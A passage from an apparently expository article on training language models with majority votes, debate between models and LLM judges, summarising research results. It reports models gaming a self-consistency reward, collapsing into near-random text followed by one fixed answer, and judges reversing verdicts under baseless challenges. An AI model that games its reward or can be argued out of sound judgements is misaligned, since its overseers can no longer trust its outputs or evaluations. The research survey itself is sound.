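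| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training on its own majority votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close on MATH-500 to the accuracy it reached when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers. Single answers from the trained model were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, by more than 20 points in one run with a smaller model on AMC, an easier mathematics competition. If the model had only learned to repeat its first majority answer to each question, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the original votes. Training on some questions must have improved its answers to others, which made the later votes more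 accurate too.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 25.9 per cent on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, where its answers averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 per cent with answers averaging 624 tokens. The model could probably already solve these problems but often rambled. If it had lacked the mathematics, it could hardly have learned it from its own votes.

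Wang and colleagues' results support this reading. They ran TTRL on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which other training had already taught to answer requests properly. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 73.2 to 77.9 per cent, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 40.3 for the untuned version. The experiments used different settings, but those are unlikely to explain such a large difference. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also cites work in which models improved after training on spurious rewards, or because their earlier training had included the test questions.

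### Wrong labels and mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right pseudo-label on only 37 per cent of the questions. Yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those based on the true answers. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong answer of £80 to the coat question gets the correct reward of 0 whether the label is £100 or £96. The most frequent answer made up 16.6 per cent of the model's responses, so when the label was wrong, most responses were also wrong but differed from it.

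A reward accuracy of 92 per cent overstates how good the reward is, because the rare errors fall on the answers that matter most. When the label is wrong, only wrong answers receive a reward of 1, and correct answers receive 0. In the example, the idealised update moves probability from £80 to £96, the incorrect label, and none to the correct answer, £100.

Scattered answers still help, for a different reason. The right answer can gain much more when it wins the vote than it loses when a wrong answer wins. If the right answer wins with a 17 per cent share, one round at β = 1 raises that share to 36 per cent, a gain of 19 points. If a wrong answer wins with 17 per cent and the right one has 5 per cent, the right answer falls to 3.9 per cent, a loss of about one point. Average accuracy therefore rises by about six points even if only 37 per cent of questions are of the first kind and the rest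 are of the second.

The protection disappears once the model concentrates on a few answers. In the 45-to-35 split on the coat question, only the "other" answers get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 20 per cent. The correct answer loses 15 points in one round. In the AIME 2024 run, reward accuracy fell from 92 per cent but stayed above 75 per cent, while label accuracy rarely rose above 50 per cent.

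Zuo and colleagues also report that some runs with an unsuitable temperature or batch size never stabilized, and that gains shrank as questions got harder, from 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gains to a lack of prior knowledge. This fits the arithmetic above, since a vote can amplify right answers only where they are already common enough to win.

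### Gains followed by collapse

A test of 30 questions gives a model little chance to find shortcuts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger training sets and measured accuracy on separate tests. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers per question.

The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When trained on MATH or past AIME problems, it roughly matched a copy trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy at first rose as fast as the copy's, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 per cent of the copy's final accuracy, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

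At the moment of collapse, the average reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. It had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that answers "7" to everything always gets full marks, because its attempts always agree. This collapse can start without a false majority, since repeating one answer also earns full marks on questions that the model used to answer correctly.

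*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse on MATH and a version of DAPO, and gives an example in which the model reasons correctly but then writes 0 as its final answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on majority votes or on the model's own confidence eventually failed for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable only with majority votes on mathematics. Many of the encouraging results come from Qwen mathematics models, so they may not hold elsewhere.

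Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained directly on the 30 AIME 2024 test questions. The model soon gave the same answer on nearly every attempt at a given question, and they suggest that learning then stopped because unanimous groups produce no update. A larger training set keeps supplying questions on which the attempts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards a shortcut. TTRL's stability on small test sets is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable in ordinary training.

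Small sets don't protect against false majorities, however. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where the accuracy of its pseudo-labels stayed close to zero throughout. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose steadily towards 100 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell from 0.8 per cent to zero. A developer who tracked only agreement would have seen a model growing more certain. The loss was larger on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent.

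Wang and colleagues ran plain TTRL on 30 combinations of model and test. They scored each model at the end of training instead of at its best point, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. The model finished above its starting accuracy in 23 cases and below it in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved in all six of its runs. These results suggest that majority-vote training usually helps but sometimes fails severely.

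### More samples and more cautious labels

The easiest remedy is to collect more votes. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 attempts per question on AMC and found that more attempts made labels and progress steadier. More votes reduce V but don't change the population majority.

They also propose a training method that updates the model more gently when a vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, although that count includes two AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed. On the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL had done such damage, the method reached 45.3 per cent, so gentler updates can prevent real harm. But when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer, the method treats the vote as reliable, and the model learns from it at nearly full strength.

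Another option is to leave close votes unlabelled. In SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), Yan and colleagues accept the leading answer as a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. If £96 has 45 per cent and £100 has 35, the lead is too small and no answer gets a positive label. If £96 had 60 per cent and £100 had 25, £96 would pass both tests despite being wrong.

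SCRL also gives negative labels. It treats an answer as wrong if it has less than 12.5 per cent of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. The uncertainty measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The uncertainty condition is meant to spare rare correct answers. In Qwen2.5-3B's first attempts at AIME 2024, wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.288 and right ones 0.208. On AMC, nearly all the negative labels were correct, but high accuracy is easy to achieve here because most rare answers are wrong anyway.

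With 32 attempts per question, SCRL and TTRL reached these accuracies:

| Model and test | Before training | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AIME 2025 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva | 10.1% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 21.4% | 31.6% | 29.5% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the gaps there are about two and three questions. The third row is stronger evidence. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the model trained with TTRL peaked at 14.5 per cent and then declined, while SCRL trained steadily.

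The smaller model did better on Minerva without the thresholds. Yan and colleagues think that its limited knowledge of physics made its answers inconsistent, and that differences in rounding and notation split the votes for the right answer. SCRL then abstained so often that the model had few positive examples to learn from. When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B's score on AIME 2025 fell to 1.2 per cent, lower than before training.

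Shafayat and colleagues were similarly cautious in choosing questions. They kept the third of the DAPO questions with the strongest majorities, and the model trained on them for three passes without collapsing. It ended up performing about as well as a model trained on true answers to the whole set. R-Zero, a training system published in 2025, takes the opposite approach. One copy of a model writes questions, and a second copy trains on majority votes over its own answers to them. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second copy's answers split about evenly. Such questions offer the most to learn, but majority votes on them are also the least reliable, so the pseudo-labels may well get worse as the questions get harder.

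Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training began. This stabilised training and gave similar accuracy. The labels no longer drift with the model, but any wrong answer that won the original vote stays in the training data.

### Softer votes

A single pseudo-label is the same whether its answer won by one vote or unanimously. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this discards the rest of the vote distribution, including correct answers that came second. A soft vote keeps them by giving each answer credit in proportion to its support.

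In the simplest soft vote, an answer's reward is its share of the votes. On the coat question, £96 gets a reward of 0.45 and £100 gets 0.35. If the remaining 20 per cent is spread evenly over four other answers, one idealised round with β = 1 moves £96 from 45 to 50 per cent and leaves £100 at 35. Under the ordinary vote, £96 rose to 69 per cent and £100 fell to 20. The soft vote does much less damage per round, which leaves more time for training on other questions to improve the model. If nothing else changes, though, the leading answer still gets the highest reward, and its advantage grows with every round.

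According to Yan and colleagues, RESTRAIN gives less weight to weakly supported labels and penalises responses that are overconfident or inconsistent with the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 16.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 40.0 on AMC, compared with 10.0 and 32.3 for TTRL. SCRL scored higher than RESTRAIN on AIME, with 21.9 per cent, but lower on AMC, with 36.1. Yan and colleagues took the RESTRAIN figures from its own paper and couldn't match every setting, so neither RESTRAIN nor SCRL is clearly ahead.

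### Voting on translations and summaries

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, extend voting to open-ended text by replacing exact matches with similarity of meaning. A small separate model, called an embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of candidate i among n candidates is its average similarity to the others:

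$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here v is a text's list of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The model writes 64 answers, and a clustering program keeps only the largest group of similar ones. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in that group become a DPO pair.

Jiang and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models on translation into English and on summaries of news and medical texts. Semantic voting improved nearly all the results, usually modestly, and never caused a large drop. Self-judging, where the model marked its own answers out of five, was much less stable. On news summaries, it cut Llama 8B's score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a reference text, from 45.5 to 1.7, while semantic voting left it at 45.5. With Qwen 7B, semantic voting raised the score from 33.9 to 42.6. Semantic voting also took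 at most about 5 per cent of the time that the self-evaluation methods needed to choose the pairs.

Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair to check that the votes carried real information. Training on the swapped pairs nearly always made the models worse, so the gains didn't come just from further training. The evidence that quality improved is weaker, because automatic measures scored all the results, most of which reward closeness to a reference. A typical translation may do well on such measures without being the most accurate. The main experiment also drew all its pairs from the original model, so it couldn't test for drift over repeated rounds.

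Semantic voting avoids the bias of a model judging its own work, but it still favors common answers. In its translation from Yoruba, GPT-4 wrongly wrote that healthy rats developed diabetes. If most of a model's attempts contained that mistake, the most typical translation would contain it too. The clustering step might also discard the few correct translations before the vote.

### Two questions with the same tally

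Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, £96, in 58 of 64 attempts at the coat question, and the right answer in 58 of 64 attempts at another question. A rule that uses only the vote counts has to treat the two questions alike. Larger samples would confirm both majorities, both would pass SCRL's thresholds, and a soft vote would give both leading answers a reward of about 0.9.

Confidence measures help only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Right answers have lower entropy on average, but a model that makes the cancelling-out mistake may still give £96 with high confidence. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often each answer appears, whether to choose a label or to estimate confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying a wrong population majority generally requires outside supervision, and they design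 their method to address only sampling error.

The script that counts the votes discards each attempt's working, which may contain evidence that the majority is wrong. On the coat question, applying the two price changes to £96 gives £92.16, which refutes the majority answer. One of the six dissenting attempts may include this calculation.

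## Debate between models

In a debate, a dissenting model can show the others a calculation that refutes their answer. Researchers use the word "debate" for two different designs. In **deliberation**, several models, usually called agents, answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, either for a fixed number of turns or until they agree. In **adversarial debate**, two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each debater has to keep defending its answer even when the other side is right.

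### Deliberation compared with a plain vote

A group of agents can beat a single agent without any conversation, simply by voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, therefore measured the effect of the group and the effect of the talk separately. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and a majority vote on these first answers gave the baseline. In the standard form of deliberation, every agent then read all the answers and gave a new one, and a vote on the last answers decided the result. These are the average accuracies:

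| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two turns of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five turns of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, two turns of debate beat a single agent, but a plain vote did better still and needed far fewer answers. Results varied widely between tasks. Qwen scored 99 per cent on arithmetic with a plain vote and 67 per cent after five turns of debate. On common-sense questions, two turns of debate raised its score from 83.0 to 85.7 per cent. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within 1.5 points of each other on the four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, found that five debate systems didn't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods on nine benchmarks, even with more computation.

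Some earlier results in favour of debate may be due to errors in the scripts that extract the final answers. With an older script, Qwen scored 75.3 per cent on GSM8K after debate and 67.0 per cent with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 per cent and the vote 94.0 per cent. The older script had missed many correct answers, and it missed more of them in the vote.

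### Why the average belief stays level

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent holds a number of counts for each possible answer, like coloured balls in an urn, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the counts. The agent picks its answer at random in proportion to its beliefs. It then adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose an agent holds S counts, with a share p of them for the right answer, and k of the n agents answer correctly. Its new belief in the right answer is

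$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{pS + k}{S + n}$$

If all the agents hold the same belief p, k is np on average, so the new belief averages (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. Belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value doesn't change, which makes it a martingale.

Say three agents each start with three counts for £100 and two for £96, so that each believes in the right answer at 60 per cent. One turn can go four ways:

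| Agents answering £100 | Chance | New belief in £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The new beliefs average exactly 60 per cent when each is weighted by its probability. A vote on the first answers is right 64.8 per cent of the time. A vote after the exchange is right slightly less often, at 64.2 per cent, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has now influenced all three agents.

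The loss can be larger if the agents talk until they agree. The urn model doesn't lead to unanimity, but suppose the agents always reach it and average belief still stays level. They must then agree on £100 in 60 per cent of debates and on £96 in the other 40 per cent. With nine agents, an immediate vote would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so the discussion would have removed the whole benefit of having a group.

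The proof covers identical agents who all see every answer. It can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours' answers, or when the agents start with different beliefs. More importantly, it assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. A dissenter who refutes £96 adds one count for £100, just as a lucky guess would. People who expect debate to work expect sound arguments to move agents more than unsound ones. The model leaves this possibility out, so only experiments can test it.

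The experiments fit the prediction of level accuracy on only some tasks. Over five turns, the Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent on medical questions and 79 per cent on choosing the most likely continuation of a text. But on formal logic it fell at every turn, from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. In arithmetic, most of the loss seems to come with the first exchange. A single Qwen agent averaged 81 per cent, while the debating agents averaged 54 per cent in the first turn that Choi and colleagues report.

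Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer. It raised Qwen's average after five turns from about 71 to 83 per cent, well above the plain vote. The rule needs an answer key, so developers can't use it on questions whose answers they don't know. It also slightly overstates how well debate works, since each turn gives an agent another chance to hit the right answer by luck and keep it. Another rule, which needs no key, had agents keep any answer that matched the previous turn's majority. It raised the average to 75 per cent, still below the plain vote.

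### Conformity and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), describe how a majority can outweigh an agent's own reasoning. In their account, a model infers an underlying idea, or concept, and answers accordingly. Its chance of giving answer z to question x, after reading answers z₁ to zₙ, is proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta} P(z|\theta)\, P(x|\theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j|\theta)$$

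where θ is a concept. The product at the end is the influence of the other answers, and each one multiplies the support for the concepts that would explain it.

Two possible concepts for the coat question are that the two changes cancel out and that they apply in sequence, which is correct. Suppose an agent initially thinks the sequential concept is twice as likely, and that each answer of £96 is three times as probable under the cancelling concept and each answer of £100 three times as probable under the sequential one. After the agent reads one £100 and three £96s, the odds for the sequential concept are 2 × 3/27, or about 0.22 to 1, so its belief in that concept has dropped from 67 to 18 per cent. It has treated the three wrong answers as separate pieces of evidence, although they may all come from one mistake that the models learned in training. Estornell and Liu prove that, in their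 model, a debate's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

Researchers tested models for conformity by giving them 11 earlier answers and varying how many agreed on a randomly chosen reply. The more answers agreed, the more often the models repeated that reply, even though the agreement didn't make it more likely to be true.

Debate still often helped in Estornell and Liu's experiments. Six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88 per cent on arithmetic after debating, compared with 53 per cent for a single copy. Because this comparison didn't include a vote among six copies, it can't show how much the conversation contributed. Replacing three of the copies with the weaker Mistral 7B lowered the score to 56 per cent. Estornell and Liu also had a model list the errors in each answer and write a corrected version before the others read it, and they filtered the answers for variety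 and relevance. Together these steps raised the score to 93 per cent for the six GPT-3.5 copies and 68 per cent for the mixed group. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving agents a memory of past debates.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared debate with a vote. Groups of three agents debated for two turns, with 100 questions per benchmark and five repetitions. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the debate for five of the ten groups.

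| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral 7B | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |

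All ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA, though some of the drops were too small to mean much individually. On GSM8K, six of the ten improved. The difference may be because arithmetic steps are easier to check than common-sense intuitions. If so, Qwen's losses on arithmetic in *Debate or Vote* are surprising. Neither experiment supports a simple rule about which subjects suit debate.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. The instructions may have encouraged this by presenting the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and requesting an updated answer. An agent that repeated its answer might seem to be ignoring the request. The models were also fairly small, and the strongest group barely changed.

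Agreement reached in this way is poor evidence of correctness. In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one turn of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third turn every wrong decision was unanimous. Adding a verifier's ballot corrected some errors before the debate but none afterwards, because the votes were no longer close enough for one ballot to change the result. If the results are used as pseudo-labels, holding a debate before the vote would turn many close votes into unanimous ones, and SCRL's rule against labelling close votes would not exclude the wrong answers among them.

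### Judges who deliberate

*Debate or Vote* tested debate between judges on one of its seven benchmarks, which consisted of 300 pairs of responses. The agents had to agree on which response in each pair human annotators had preferred. Five Llama agents matched the annotators 49.7 per cent of the time with a vote and 52.7 per cent after five turns of debate. Three GPT-4 agents matched them 56.1 per cent of the time with a vote and 54.6 per cent after three turns. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so both groups judged poorly with or without debate. These figures measure agreement with people, and can't show whether a particular bias, such as favouring long answers, grew or shrank.

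The same arithmetic applies to biases as to wrong answers. If every judge slightly prefers longer essays and gives weight to the others' opinions, discussion can turn that preference into a firm group verdict. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group settles on a collective bias once conformity passes a critical level, which depends on the initial bias and the amount of randomness in the agents' answers. Below that level, the randomness keeps opinions mixed. A developer whose judges agree after discussion should therefore also look at how they voted beforehand.

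### Two debaters and a judge who hasn't read the story

Adversarial debate has a better record, at least in the setting Khan, Hughes and colleagues designed for it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, with one debater assigned to defend each.

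The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three turns, with at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, they used **consultancy**, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

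| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed more than half the gap between a judge with no help and one with full information. The models are from an earlier generation, but the experiment is still useful because it directly tested what happens when debaters optimise for a judge's approval.

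To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to convince. The main judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and neither copy saw the story. Selecting text by the judge model's own preferences also inflates scores in self-refinement. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell, as expected, when the consultants became more persuasive, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

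In debate, the same selection raised the judge's accuracy. Both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the correct answer gained more. The gain also appeared with judges whose preferences were not used in the selection. The language-model judge was 76 per cent accurate, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for arguing the correct answer when the debaters are otherwise equal. Khan and colleagues take this as support for the old hope that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

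The choice of questions probably helped. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every human reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and found unambiguous, so the story always contained good evidence for one side. The essay on school hours has no hidden correct answer that a debater could support with quotes.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

In self-training, the judge usually sees the whole question and the whole answer, so a debater can't help by revealing hidden text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested that situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a grid-based logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison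 condition, only the proposer spoke.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with macro-F1. F1 combines two rates, how often a label is right when the judge gives it and how many of the true cases the judge finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" labels. If 60 per cent of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is 37.5 per cent because it never finds an error.

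| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, it mainly kept the judge from approving wrong solutions, cutting that error by 7 to 10 percentage points. This error does the most harm in training. If a judge approves 55 of 60 right solutions and 20 of 40 wrong ones, 27 per cent of the rewards go to wrong solutions. If it approves four fewer wrong ones, that share drops to 23 per cent.

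In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and after it commented, the judge checked solutions much less often and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis.

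A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no difference. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by having one model answer, one criticise and one judge. The results concern the accuracy of reward labels from fixed models. They don't show what happens when a model trains on those labels and can learn to make mistakes that the critic overlooks.

### Why some debates help

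In Khan and colleagues' debates, the debaters have read a story that the judge has not, so they can give the judge new information. This is the most obvious difference from ordinary deliberation, where copies of a model have all read the same question and have little new information to exchange. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier work the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

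When agents have different information, some of it may be false. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a vote among agents who had the same information as the debaters but didn't talk to each other. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ethics questions it was worse for all three models tested. Debate helped only when most agents were misinformed and a vote would therefore have failed. On one test set, a single correctly informed agent produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain that three did, while a single misinformed agent caused only 25 to 28 per cent of the damage that three did. Correct information spread somewhat better than false information there, but a vote could already limit the harm from one misinformed agent without any discussion.

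The judges in the code and puzzle experiments could see everything, so hidden information isn't essential. The critic's advantage was its skill at finding an input that broke the program or a square that contradicted the pattern, and the judge could then confirm the fault.

Assigning debaters to opposing sides prevents the conformity seen in deliberation, because a debater can't join the majority. But it also means that somebody must defend the wrong answer, sometimes convincingly. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, but it had to choose its position before the speeches and keep it. This seems to preserve useful disagreement without forcing the critic to argue against an answer it agrees with.

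Checkable evidence makes it harder for a persuasive debater to mislead the judge. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a story, and a judge can redo a price calculation. Even a verified quotation can mislead, though, if the debater leaves out the next sentence. Checking helps less with the essay on school hours, where a debater might quote a real weakness and exaggerate its importance.

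The judge also needs an incentive to put accuracy above agreement. Khan and colleagues assigned the debaters to win and the judge to find the right answer. In deliberation, the agents have both jobs, and the usual instructions contain no penalty for giving way to a confident mistake. A developer can train a judge for accuracy by rewarding correct verdicts, but that requires some questions with known answers. Rewarding it for matching the debate's outcome would measure only consistency, as *SERL*'s reward for the judge does. None of these experiments varied all four conditions, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

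### Changing a judge's mind after the verdict

A judge that has seen both sides may still change its verdict if one side keeps arguing. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers and then challenged their verdicts. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some gave reasons to prefer the other answer, and some claimed that experts disagreed.

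Without a challenge, the judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when Dutta and Moharir repeated the question, and none after a neutral invitation to reconsider. When a challenge supported the answer they had rejected, the judges reversed 49 per cent of their verdicts. The claim about experts was the most effective challenge, with 74 per cent of verdicts reversed, although it contained no information about the answers.

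When the judges reconsidered, they reversed 54 per cent of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45 per cent of those that agreed. Since about two thirds of the original verdicts matched the human choice, 64 per cent of the reversals moved away from it. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the verdicts likely to be reversed, because it was always at least 70 out of 100.

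In another version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to support without regard to the original verdict. Reversals fell to 19.4 per cent, and the judges didn't move towards the supported answer any more than they did after neutral reconsideration. This is hard to reconcile with the 49 per cent figure, because half of the challenges should still have opposed the verdict and pulled the judge towards the other answer. The safest reading is that a challenge can easily unsettle these two judges but can't reliably steer them to a chosen answer.

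The judges' verdicts didn't settle with more discussion either. When the judges faced three challenges in a row, 10 per cent of their verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39 per cent after the claim about experts and 19 per cent after the final argument from evidence. If a developer used such verdicts as training labels, some labels would depend on when the conversation stopped.

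## Loss of diversity among candidates

Debates, votes and pairwise comparisons all need candidates that differ. If ten attempts at the coat question all give the same wrong answer, £96, a debate has no competing answer to expose the mistake and a judge has no better one to choose. Training on selected answers tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, because each round makes the preferred ones more common.

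### How selection uses up variation

In the earlier example of three rounds with a biased judge, selection removed almost all the low-scoring answers, so the variance of the judge's marks fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The variance of true quality fell only from 0.24 to 0.23, because about a third of the answers were still right and the rest wrong. The judge had few differences left to select on, although the answers still varied in quality.

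Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. A fixed judge repeatedly picks one of K candidates, with probability proportional to w = e^q, where q is judged quality. The next model trains only on the winners and reproduces them exactly. The average w then rises in each round by at least

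$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(w)}{w_{\max}}$$

where w_max is the highest value that any candidate reaches. The guaranteed gain shrinks to nothing as the marks converge, and in the end only the top-scoring outputs survive.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. When a separately trained classifier favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model ended up generating almost nothing else. In another run, the classifier favoured any picture it could label confidently, whatever the class. The class sizes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

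### Entropy, distinct answers and pass@k

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of distinct answers in a sample. **Entropy** also takes account of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Here p_a is the probability of answer a. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and e^H can be read as an effective number of answers. When the ten attempts at the coat question split 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 among five distinct answers, the entropy is 1.42 and the effective number is 4.1. If eight of ten later attempts give £96 and two give £100, the effective number drops to 1.6.

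For essays, researchers instead measure how similar the texts are in meaning, often with an embedding model like the one in semantic voting. The Vendi score turns those similarities into an effective number of different texts, so ten paraphrases of one essay count as little more than one.

**Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p,

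$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over all the questions in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and the two can move in opposite directions. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time on each of two questions has a pass@1 of 30 per cent and a pass@16 of 99.7 per cent. If training makes it always right on one question and always wrong on the other, pass@1 rises to 50 per cent while pass@16 falls to 50.

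### Judging candidates of nearly equal quality

A narrower pool also makes the verdicts less reliable. Suppose a judge's estimate of the quality gap between two answers has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. It then picks the better answer this often:

| Quality gap | Better answer second | Better answer first | Random order |
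|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 76% | 57% |

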